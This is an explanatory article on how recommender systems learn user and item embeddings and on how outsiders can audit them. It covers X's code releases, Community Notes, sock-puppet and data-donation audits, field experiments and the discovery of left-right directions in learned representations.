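# Making Recommender System Representations Readable to Regulators, Journalists and Citizens

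## What a recommender learns and who needs to understand it

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects a few items from a large pool to show a particular user. Recommenders choose what appears in the Facebook feed, on the YouTube home page and in the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter). According to *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), most recommenders on social media pick the items most likely to draw clicks, likes, comments, reshares and other reactions the platform can measure.

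To make that prediction, many recommenders give every user and every item a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. The list can be read as a position in a space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Unlike a map's axes, which people chose, the axes of this space come out of training without names. Anyone who wants to know what the system has learned about politics or news therefore has to work out afterwards what the positions mean.

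### From behaviour to positions

The simplest method is matrix factorization. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item, where each cell counts how often that user clicked or shared that item. Most cells are empty. The algorithm searches for a short list of numbers p for each user and q for each item, such that the inner product p · q (the two lists multiplied number by number, then added up) is close to the count in the cell. It then scores the empty cells the same way and recommends the items with the highest scores.

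Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, built such a model from the public posts of nearly 40,000 French Twitter users. They counted how often each user had linked to each of some 426,000 web domains, and found that the model predicted best with twelve numbers per user and per domain. About 35% of its top ten suggestions were domains that users had shared in data held back for testing, compared with roughly 0.01% for random guessing. The model received no information about anyone's politics, age or gender, or about what the linked pages contained. But it places people who share the same sites closer together, so it can pick up politics indirectly, and a few of the twelve numbers correlated with users' left-right positions.

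Platforms have more behaviour to work with. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, set out how Twitter's engineers turned follows, favourites, replies, retweets and ad clicks into positions for users, tweets and advertisers, in a network of more than a billion entities and a hundred billion links. Each kind of link gets its own list of numbers too, and the score of a link is (source + link type) · target. Training takes a real link, say a user following an account, and makes fake ones by swapping one end for another entity of the same type. It then adjusts the numbers to raise

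log σ(score of the real link) + Σ log σ(−score of each fake link),

where σ squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Real links end up with high scores and fake ones with low scores. A fake link is only a link that the network probably does not contain. It is no evidence that the user dislikes the account, and may just mean that the user never came across it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

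Suppose each list had only two numbers. The user's list is (0.8, 0.3), item A's is (0.9, 0.2) and item B's is (0.1, 0.9). The user's score for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. For B it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35, so A ranks above B.

Rotating every point by 90 degrees around the origin turns (x, y) into (−y, x). This changes all the coordinates but leaves both scores the same. The last column of the table shows a stretch instead, which becomes relevant later.

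| | Original | Rotated by 90° | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.3) |
| Item A | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.9) | (0.45, 0.2) |
| Item B | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.9) |
| Score of A | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Score of B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Any rotation R, not just one of 90 degrees, leaves inner products unchanged, because (Ru) · (Rv) = u · v. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, note that if one set of user and item positions solves the standard training problem, every rotated copy solves it equally well. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) reaches the same result for models that learn from comparisons between items, where even unlimited data could determine the positions only up to a rotation or a mirror image.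 When engineers retrain a model on the same behaviour, its coordinates can therefore end up rotated while its recommendations stay the same.

A latent dimension is one coordinate of the space. Suppose an analyst names the second dimension "sport" because B, a sports page, has a high second coordinate (0.9) and A has a low one (0.2). After the rotation, A's second coordinate is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. The label would now wrongly identify A as the sports page, although no user would see any difference in the feed.

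A direction is a weighted combination of latent dimensions that ranks users or items. For example, the first coordinate minus the second gives A a score of 0.7, the user 0.5 and B −0.8. When the direction is rotated together with the points, it becomes the first coordinate plus the second, and the scores stay the same. An analyst who defines a direction by known items at its two ends, rather than by coordinate numbers, can find it again after any rotation.

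A cluster is a group of users or items that lie close together. A third item, C, at (0.8, 0.2) is 0.1 away from A and about 0.99 away from B, so A and C form a small cluster and B is outside it. Rotation also preserves these distances.

Stretching does not preserve them. In the last column of the table, every user's first coordinate has doubled and every item's has halved. The scores are unchanged, but A and B have moved closer, and their cosine similarity (a common measure of closeness, based on the angle between two positions) has risen from 0.32 to 0.46. Steck and colleagues show that training allows this stretch when it penalises the size of the combined user-item product, but not when it penalises user and item positions separately. They simulated 1,000 items in five known clusters, and the stretches allowed by the first penalty gave very different results for which items were alike.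 Ruling out the stretch does not fully solve the problem. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) points out that two penalties can each give a unique answer but produce different distances between users. To judge a claim that two groups "sit close together" in a recommender, a reader needs to know how its builders trained it and how the analyst measured closeness.

Some models allow fewer rotations. Faverjon and colleagues used a version of matrix factorization that forbids negative numbers, which rules out the rotated points in the table because they contain −0.3 and −0.9. Studying single latent dimensions makes more sense in such a model, but somebody still has to compare them with outside information to name them.

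### Finding candidates, then ranking them

Large recommenders usually work in two steps, because a big neural network cannot examine millions of items each time someone opens an app. The first step finds candidates, often by taking the inner product of the user's vector and item vectors. An item's vector does not depend on who is looking, so engineers can compute all the item vectors in advance and index them for fast search, as *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) explains. The second step ranks the candidates with a slower, more detailed model.

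In its overview of the code it updated in May 2026, X (2026) describes two main sources of posts for the For You feed. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest are posts from everyone else, which a retrieval model finds by the inner product between the user's position and each post's position. According to *Phoenix*, that model's documentation, this search narrows millions of posts to hundreds or thousands. A second model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying, reposting, lingering or muting the author. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. Further rules hold back repeated authors and adjust the scores of posts from outside the user's network.

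So the positions determine which strangers' posts the system considers, and a second step sets their order on the screen. In the small example, the first step might retrieve both A and B, and the second might then put B on top because it predicts that the user will reply to it. Posts from followed accounts may bypass the inner-product search. Even a correct political label on the retrieval space therefore explains only part of such a feed.

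Newer generative recommenders use a language model to write out a code for the next item, whereas older systems look up nearby points. Most still pass candidates to a ranker. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems at Taobao, JD and Pinterest that pass on between 100 and 1,500. Some now do the ranking too. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Yandex Music that replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages, and the number of active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. That model keeps a series of internal lists for a user's history, so the idea of each user as one point fits it only loosely.

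### Regulators, journalists and citizens

People outside the company do not all want the same explanation. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) gives the example of a music service, where the artist, the listener and the record label each need to know different things about the same recommendations, and someone has to find out what each needs before designing any explanation. The same is true of recommendations of political content.

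A regulator has to determine whether a company has met a legal duty. One odd feed proves little, so the regulator needs evidence about the system as a whole that a second examiner could reproduce and the company could contest. A typical task is to check whether a platform's public account of its recommender matches the system it runs. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) lists this among the main things an audit can do.

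A journalist is more likely to ask whether the feed favours a political side. On X the accusation has come from both directions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026), from a German media research institute, notes that many conservatives felt held back under the earlier management, while critics of the present owner, Elon Musk, say that the platform promotes him and his allies. Judging whether a feed favours one side requires a baseline, such as a feed sorted by time or that side's share of all posts. Stray and colleagues warn that the ranking formula can mislead, because a heavy weight on one type of content does not mean that users see a lot of it. How much they see also depends on how much of it other people post.

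Citizens want to know what the system assumes about them and whether they can change it. "(0.8, 0.3)" could be an honest answer to the first question, but it wouldn't help them. Stray and colleagues argue that platforms should tell people which interests and attributes they have inferred, which actions led to each inference, and how to correct a wrong or unwanted one. They mention a user who was shown an advertisement that asked "COMING OUT? NEED HELP?" He would want to know what he had done to prompt it. Users can sometimes change what the system shows them without understanding the representation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that Twitter's formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, so a little time spent marking posts "not interested" could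 improve a feed.

### Disclosure, explanation and output audit

Disclosure means the company publishes its code or documentation. This shows which signals the system uses and how its stages connect, but it rarely explains why a given post appeared. Twitter released its code in March 2023 but withheld the trained models and the data, citing users' privacy. The code contained instructions for learning from behaviour but not what the system had learned. Even the weights for likes and replies were in a separate file, which Twitter had to publish separately. Narayanan also argues, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that data matters more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

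Since May 2026, X has included a small trained model with its code, a "mini" version with 256 numbers per embedding, so outsiders can now run the pipeline from end to end. But there is less to read in the code itself. X says it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI points out that earlier code openly singled out Musk's posts and kept separate measurements for Republicans and Democrats, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model. He also believes the model leans to the right because angry content draws reactions, but this is an argument about incentives, which nobody can settle by reading the code.

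Explaining how a trained model arrives at its scores means describing, in terms people can follow, what a direction or cluster corresponds to and how much it affects the result. *Depolarizing and Moderating Social Media with AI* (Ramaciotti, 2024) describes the basic method, comparing the model's unnamed space with reference data whose meaning is already known. Political scientists have such data because they have long placed parties and voters in spaces whose axes stand for issues. The obstacle is lack of access to the platforms' own systems. Twitter offered researchers neither its model nor a record of what it had recommended to whom, so Faverjon and colleagues trained their own recommender. They could examine all of that model, but no platform uses it.

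An output audit tests what the recommender shows to which users. It is usually the most direct evidence for the journalist's question because it covers the whole chain, including the second-stage ranker and the filters. It provides weaker evidence about causes. If left-leaning users mostly receive item A, the reason could be their positions, the ranking weights, or that the accounts they follow post a lot of A. An output audit also cannot show which coordinates a system uses, because every rotated copy of the model produces the same feed.

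A citizen who wants to correct a profile needs some explanation of it, and a pattern across thousands of other people's feeds will not help much. A regulator will often need the company's disclosure, an output audit to test its claims, and an explanation to find the part of the system responsible when the test fails. Stray and colleagues expected auditors with legal backing to get internal code and controlled access to user data. Journalists and most researchers have to collect their evidence from outside the company.

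## Getting evidence about a closed recommender

An outsider can read the code a platform publishes, run test accounts on the platform, ask users to share what they saw, or pay users to change their feeds for a few weeks. Only reading the code can let an outsider examine a representation directly, and only if the company also publishes a trained model. The other methods show what the recommender does to people's feeds. EU law also gives some researchers a right to request data held by the platforms.

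### X's code releases

X is the only major social network that has opened parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The releases differ a good deal, but the differences are easy to miss because "weights" can mean two things, and a release may include only one of them. Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, including its embeddings. Ranking weights are the multipliers used to combine predicted likes, replies and reports into one score.

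| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Yes, in a separate file | No | No | Yes |
| Trained model | No | No | Small frozen copy | Training code, but not the live model |
| Data | No | No | 537,000 sports posts and one sample history | Synthetic data |
| Can outsiders run it? | No | No | Yes, on the sports posts | Yes, in reduced form |

Twitter's 2023 release let people read the ranking formula. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75. But the release left out the feature sets. The old system at least had hundreds of hand-made features, as helloai points out in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, so a reader could see what the engineers had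 thought worth measuring.

The January 2026 release replaced most of that with a single large model and did not include the trained model. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, called the release readable but not runnable. The file list in *x-algorithm/phoenix* (2026) shows Python code, tests and a readme. Leibniz-HBI noted that the Grok model's part in choosing posts was still unclear. Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the next big update came on 15 May, almost four months later. It changed 187 files and added the small trained model.

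Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports for the Russian site SecurityLab that on 13 August X added the live ranking weights, its filtering code and its model training code. The weights were 0.5 for a predicted like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing by copied link and −234 for a report. They apply to predicted probabilities, not to actual reports, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct people who had quickly concluded that it did. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts 0.00002 × 234 = 0.00468, a little under half as much.

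The values also go out of date, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warned in 2023. Mick, a commentator who reads each release, tracked the weight for "not interested" in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. The penalty grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to a like, because the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" now cancels about 79 likes, compared with 86 in August. Anyone who quotes a weight should give its date and the other weights it offsets.

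Reading the code takes little beyond time and some engineering skill, but it is harder to know whether the code matches the running system. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, whom the company SpaceXAI invited to help with the release, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that releasing the running model weights alone could lead to fraud and would still not establish which system X had released. Tang draws a comparison with operating systems, where each component has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the component. Without some check of that kind, the repository is a detailed and useful account by X of its own system, but it cannot prove what ran on a given day.

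### Can outsiders inspect the embeddings?

Outsiders can inspect some recommender models. According to *Phoenix*, the May archive contains one model for retrieval and one for ranking, each with 1.4 GB of embedding tables. The tables have a million rows each for users, posts and authors. The archive also has ready-made positions for about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window, and a sample history of three posts, about the NFL, NBA and NHL.

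X's own documents give different figures for the model's size. The main overview gives 256 numbers per embedding and two layers, while *Phoenix* gives 128 numbers and four layers. The file size fits either embedding width, because three million rows take up about 1.5 billion bytes with either 128 numbers at four bytes each or 256 numbers at two bytes each. Anyone who uses the model should check the configuration file in the archive.

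Accounts also share rows in the tables. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each account's ID into two row numbers, and the model builds the account's embedding from those two rows. X has far more than a million accounts, so unrelated people end up with the same row, and a single row can't be read as one user's politics.

The sample posts contain no politics either, since X filtered them by the topic "Sports". To find where political posts lie, an analyst would have to supply the IDs of known posts and authors and run them through the model. The documentation explains how to enter a different history, so this test looks feasible for posts that existed when X took the snapshot. Later posts would map to rows that the model had learned from other posts.

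Even a clean result would describe only the small model. X trained it on the same engagement data as the live model, but the live model is larger, has wider embeddings and is trained continuously. A direction found in the May copy cannot be applied directly to the live model, because the two models do not share coordinates. The August release does not solve this problem. *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the repository, lists the live model weights, the search indexes and the method for building each user's history among the things X left out. Because the repository does not let anyone inspect the production representation, some researchers have instead tried to reconstruct X's embedding from data that users donated.

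### Community Notes: a system anyone can recompute

Outsiders can check one of X's systems, Community Notes, from start to finish, because X publishes its code, notes and ratings. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. Like a recommender, the algorithm learns positions for people from their behaviour, though it does not help choose posts for the feed.

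Wojcik, Hilgard, Judd and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the programme's original name), set out the basic model. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r̂(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n).

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(u) measures how generous the user is, and i(n) measures how helpful the note seems to people in general. The factors f(u) and f(n) are single numbers that raise the predicted rating when their signs match and lower it when they differ. Training fits all these numbers to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values that is five times as strong for the i terms as for the factors. As a result, good ratings are explained by shared viewpoint where possible, and only what is left over is attributed to the note itself. In the basic version, a note needs an i(n) of about 0.40 to count as helpful.

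For example, suppose μ = 0.2 and every user has i(u) = 0. Note A has i(n) = 0.5 and f(n) = 0, so the model predicts a rating of 0.7 from everyone. Note B has i(n) = 0.1 and f(n) = 0.6, so the model predicts 0.9 from a user with f(u) = 1 and −0.3 from a user with f(u) = −1. If nine users with f(u) = 1 and one with f(u) = −1 rate B, its average prediction is 0.78, which is higher than A's, but X would show A and not B.

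The formula contains no political term, so the claim that f measures politics needs outside evidence. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, found that early contributors tended to rate notes from the other political side as unhelpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested the claim more directly in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*. They analysed 135 million ratings of 1.9 million notes and compared the results with ideology scaling data from 13 countries, which estimate people's political positions from behaviour such as which politicians they follow. The learned factor captured the main political divide in each country, although the algorithm was not given that divide as an input.

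They also found that the system's design makes it fail on the most polarising content. Under the formula, a note that one camp likes and the other rejects gets a large factor and a small i(n), so it stays hidden even if it is accurate.

Anyone with a capable computer can recompute all this without X's permission. The scale can come out reversed, just as a recommender's positions can come out rotated, so an analyst needs some accounts or posts of known politics to tell which end is which. The public files also hide the raters' account names, so the analyst can place a rater on the scale but can't identify them.

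### Sock-puppet accounts

No comparable release exists for the feeds of TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, so people who study them mostly look at their recommendations. Researchers run sock-puppet accounts to see what a platform recommends to a given kind of user. Because they control what each account follows and watches, they can make two accounts that differ in only one respect.

Global Witness, a campaign group, used a small version of this method before the German federal election of February 2025. Its researchers opened three new accounts on each of TikTok, X and Instagram. From each account, they followed the four largest parties and their leaders and engaged with the top posts of each, so that the account would look like that of a politically interested user with no party preference. They then counted the partisan posts that the "For You" feeds recommended from accounts the test users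 did not follow. Of these posts, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported the AfD, a far-right party then polling at about 20%.

The gap is large enough that the platforms should explain it. But three accounts per platform are too few to show how common such feeds were, and poll support is a questionable baseline because AfD supporters may have posted far more videos than other parties' supporters.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni, West and colleagues (2020) traced commenters who moved from milder channels to more extreme ones over several years. They also collected YouTube's recommendations, but without personalisation, so the data could not show what YouTube had recommended to those commenters.

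In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak, Chhabra and colleagues (2023) added personalisation by training 100,000 sock puppets on videos of different political leanings and then letting them follow the recommendations. The recommendations matched each account's politics, and the match grew closer as the account followed more of them, especially for right-leaning accounts. Channels the team classed as problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, though over 36% of the accounts came across at least one. Reported separately, the two figures would give readers very different impressions.

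A puppet that always clicks the next suggestion also behaves unlike most real viewers. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Rivera-Lanas and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by giving bots the viewing histories of real people. One bot then watched what the real person had watched next, while others watched only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. This does not contradict Haroon and colleagues, because recommendations can lean towards a user's politics and still be less partisan than what that user would have chosen.

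Sock puppets are the cheapest way to audit a feed, and a newsroom can run a few by hand. Larger tests need phones or servers, separate internet connections and people to classify the posts. Platforms generally forbid fake accounts and may detect them. The main limitation is that a puppet shows what the system would do for a similar user, but not whether many such users exist.

### Data donation

Data donation collects evidence from the feeds of real people, who install a browser extension or pass on records they have downloaded. In a well-known example, Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), more than 37,000 volunteers in 91 countries installed an extension that let them report videos they wished they had not seen. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they reported.

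That number needs to be compared with the share of all viewing that comes from recommendations, which a YouTube executive, Neal Mohan, had put at over 70% of watch time in 2018. By that measure, recommended videos would be no more regrettable than others. Mozilla's second comparison is more telling. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, though they had chosen to join a project about regrets.

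A better design records a comparison feed for the same person at the same moment. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this design on Twitter in early 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the posts the algorithm chose for each participant and the posts a feed sorted by time would have shown, then asked the participants about both. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Participants did not prefer the political posts it had picked for them. Because both feeds belong to the same user, differences between volunteers and other users cannot explain the gap, although they still limit how far it generalises.

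Recruiting volunteers to donate their feeds is expensive, and so is protecting the data, which reveals a lot about the volunteers and the friends who post in their feeds. Researchers also face legal risk. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, ended a project in which about 1,500 volunteers were donating their Instagram feeds, after what it described as threats from Facebook. Donation also works badly for phone apps, because a browser extension cannot record what an app shows.

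### Field experiments

None of this establishes whether a feed changes what people think. Researchers can only establish that by altering the feeds of randomly chosen people and leaving other people's feeds unchanged.

Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) studied X's feed without the platform's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy.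 Their party loyalties and hostility to the other side did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The team's explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed because people kept following them. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months in 2020 and found no significant effect on polarisation. A study that only removes the algorithm, as this one did, can miss effects the algorithm has already had.

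The *Nature* result is from 2023, before X rebuilt its recommender around a single large model. It supports the accusation that the feed favoured conservatives at that time, but it is not direct evidence about the present feed. Paying a few thousand people to participate for seven weeks is expensive, and the system may change the following month.

An experiment can also test the effect of one kind of post in a feed. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, wrote a browser extension that reordered X feeds as the page loaded. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants saw either more or fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents. On a 100-point scale, feelings toward the other party became about two points colder among participants who saw more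 of these posts and about two points warmer among those who saw fewer. This is good evidence that such posts affect people, but it does not show how many of them X's own ranking adds.

Working with the company gives researchers a much larger sample. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), several of them Twitter employees, used a group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. They found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The drawback is that researchers depend on the company. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during the 2020 study, so the feed treated as normal in that experiment differed somewhat from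 Meta's usual one.

### Why audits of the same system disagree

Nobody can look up the correct answer for a real platform, so when two audits disagree, it is hard to tell whether the recommender or the auditors caused the difference. To avoid this problem, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, simulated a social media recommender whose behaviour they could observe in full and tried different audit methods on it. The methods led to different conclusions about the same recommender.

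Correct measurements of the same recommender can disagree about whether it favors one political side, depending on the baseline and the account used. Suppose 30% of the political posts in a woman's recommended feed come from the right. If the right produces only 20% of the political posts from accounts she follows, the recommender has increased its share by half compared with a chronological feed. If the right produces 40% of political posts across the whole platform, the recommender has cut its share by a quarter against that baseline. A new test account with no history might get a feed in which 50% of the political posts come from the right.

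Averaging can distort the results even more. Suppose nine light users each see ten political posts a day, one of them from the right, and one heavy user sees 110, 99 of them from the right. On average, 18% of a user's political posts are right-wing, but 108 of the 200 political posts shown that day, or 54%, came from the right. The first figure is suited to studying typical users and the second to studying total reach, so an audit is very hard to interpret if the auditors don't say which one they used.

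### Choosing a route by question

| Question | Where to start | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Has the platform changed its ranking rules? | Dated copies of the published code | Whether the copy includes the ranking weights, and which settings are missing |
| What does a new user with given interests get? | Sock-puppet accounts | How much each side posts, and how many accounts would make the result stable |
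| What do real users see? | Data donation, with a comparison feed recorded at the same time | Who volunteers, and whether to average over users or over posts |
| Does the recommender push people further than their own choices would? | Bots that copy real viewing histories | What the real users went on to watch |
| Does the feed change opinions? | A field experiment | Whether it switches the algorithm on, off or both |
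| Has the model learned a political divide? | A published model and data | Which accounts of known politics will anchor the scale |

A journalist on a deadline will usually end up using sock puppet accounts. It helps to write down the baseline and the counting rule before looking at any feeds, and to keep screen recordings so that the platform or another newsroom can check the count. If the question is about the whole public's feeds, a few sock puppets are better used to decide whether a data donation study is worth paying for.

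## Finding a political direction in the representation

To find a political direction in a recommender's representation, an analyst first needs to know some users' politics from another source. A questionnaire can cover a few hundred volunteers, but not tens of thousands of accounts. Researchers in Paris instead estimated users' positions from the politicians they follow, then searched the representation for a direction that puts the same users in roughly the same order.

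Two studies found a left-right direction in the representations that recommenders had learned. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, reconstructed the space behind X's "Who to follow" suggestions. Faverjon and colleagues (2026) looked inside the recommender they had trained on shared links. The X result is harder to interpret because the researchers used follower links both to measure people's politics and to reconstruct the space.

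### A political yardstick from follower links

The yardstick comes from ideology scaling, which starts with a table of which users follow which members of parliament (MPs). Pablo Barberá, a political scientist, adapted the method to Twitter on the assumption that people tend to follow politicians close to their own views. The probability that user i follows MP j is

P(i follows j) = σ(α(i) + β(j) − γ‖φ(i) − φ(j)‖²),

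where σ again turns any number into a probability. The term α(i) is higher for users who follow many accounts, and β(j) is higher for popular MPs. The φ terms are the positions of the user and the MP, and γ sets how quickly the probability falls as the distance between them grows.

Suppose there is only one dimension, α is 0 and γ is 1. A user at position 2 has a 22% chance of following an MP at 2.5 whose β is −1, but only a 0.7% chance of following an equally popular MP at 4. If the second MP is nationally famous and has a β of 2, the chance rises to 12%. The model can therefore account for someone following a famous opponent without placing that person closer to the opponent.

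Researchers observe only the follows, so they look for the positions that make those follows most probable. For large networks they use correspondence analysis, a fast approximation that compresses the table of who follows whom into a few coordinates per person. The resulting axes, like a recommender's, have no fixed meaning.

To find a political direction in the representation, researchers use the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on scales from 0 to 10. On the Left-Right scale, 0 is the leftmost position, 5 is the centre and 10 is the rightmost. The researchers average the coordinates of each party's MPs and find the weighted sum of coordinates that best reproduces the experts' scores. They then apply the same weights to every user's coordinates. Some users end up below 0 or above 10, because the scale was made for parties, and individuals can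 be more extreme than parties.

Describing French politics takes more than one scale. *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues, 2024) places French MPs on four: left-right, nationalism, the European Union and hostility to elites. Liberal-right and nationalist MPs partly overlapped on the left-right scale but differed on nationalism and hostility to elites. For the X study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used estimated positions on two scales, left-right and anti-elite, from *Attitudinally-positioned European sample dataset* (Ramaciotti Morales, Royo-Letelier and colleagues, 2024). That dataset covers 494,065 accounts that each follow at least three MPs, so it includes only people who know something about national politics.

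### How good is the yardstick?

In *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*, Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to almost a million accounts and tested the results. Their party positions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the experts' scores, and the average error was 0.63 points on the ten-point scale. This fit is less impressive than it looks because, for the 2023 survey, they matched 11 parties using ten coordinates and a constant, which is enough to reproduce any set of 11 scores exactly. The match was imperfect only because of a penalty on large weights.

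The second test is more useful because it relies on the short biographies in users' profiles, which the scaling never used. Human annotators and a language model separately marked biographies that revealed a political stance. The share of users marked as left-wing rose steadily towards the left end of the scale. The positions separated users with opposite stances reasonably well on every scale tested, and very well on most. However, the test provides less evidence about users near the middle, because people who state their politics in a profile are easier to place.

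It is also hard to know what to call a scale. Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure*, compared the X accounts with a representative survey of the French public on eight political attitudes. Among the X accounts, hostility to elites and opposition to EU integration had a correlation of 0.97, while the strongest correlation between any two attitudes in the survey was 0.41. People who follow several MPs may have more consistent views than the public. But the method could also exaggerate their consistency, since it computes all the scales from the same few coordinates and calibrates them on the same few parties. If a direction in a French recommender matches the anti-elite scale, "anti-EU" would probably describe it about as well.

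### Reconstructing X's space

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recruited volunteers in France through newspapers, radio and Twitter ads. The volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded which accounts X suggested they follow. From January 2023 to May 2024, 682 of them contributed more than 2.5 million suggestions, covering over 105,000 accounts. The researchers kept the 26,338 accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers and added the volunteers themselves, for a total of 26,509.

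Many of these accounts are not typical, although the paper describes them as regular users. The median account had nearly 8,000 followers, and up to 30% carried the old blue tick that Twitter gave to public figures, journalists and influential organisations. The study therefore covers mostly accounts that X promotes to other people, and includes few people who mainly read.

The researchers also collected the follower links among the 26,509 accounts. They gave each account a list of 256 numbers, the length X had used, and trained the lists on real and fake links, using the scoring formula Twitter's engineers had published. Some of the fake links joined a volunteer to a friend of a friend whom X had not suggested. These links are harder to tell from real suggestions than links to random strangers are, because 62% of X's suggestions were friends of friends.

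Training had to balance two kinds of evidence. The researchers minimised

m × (error on suggestions) + (1 − m) × (error on follows),

and tried different values of the mixing weight m. The model predicted links best when m was 0.626.

They tested the finished model on suggestions they had left out of training. It reached an AUC of 0.70, meaning that about 70% of the time it scored a real suggestion above a friend of a friend that X had not suggested. Guessing would give 0.5. Three simple rules, such as suggesting the friends of friends with the most followers, did worse than guessing. That may be because the test included many popular accounts as wrong answers, so 0.5 is the more useful comparison.

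An AUC of 0.70 shows that the reconstruction captures something about how X chose its suggestions, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The reconstruction is not a copy of X's embedding. Other arrangements of the accounts might predict the suggestions equally well, and the reconstruction omits the further rules X applies after the inner product. The data came only from desktop browsers and was collected before X rebuilt its recommender.

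### The direction that best matches each trait

Of the 26,509 accounts, 8,249 also had a Left-Right position in the political dataset. To find the political direction, the researchers looked for the 256 weights that made the weighted sum correlate as strongly as possible with those positions.

A small example shows why they searched for a direction instead of checking the 256 coordinates one at a time. Suppose four people have the following coordinates and Left-Right scores.

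| Person | First coordinate | Second coordinate | First minus second | Left-Right score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

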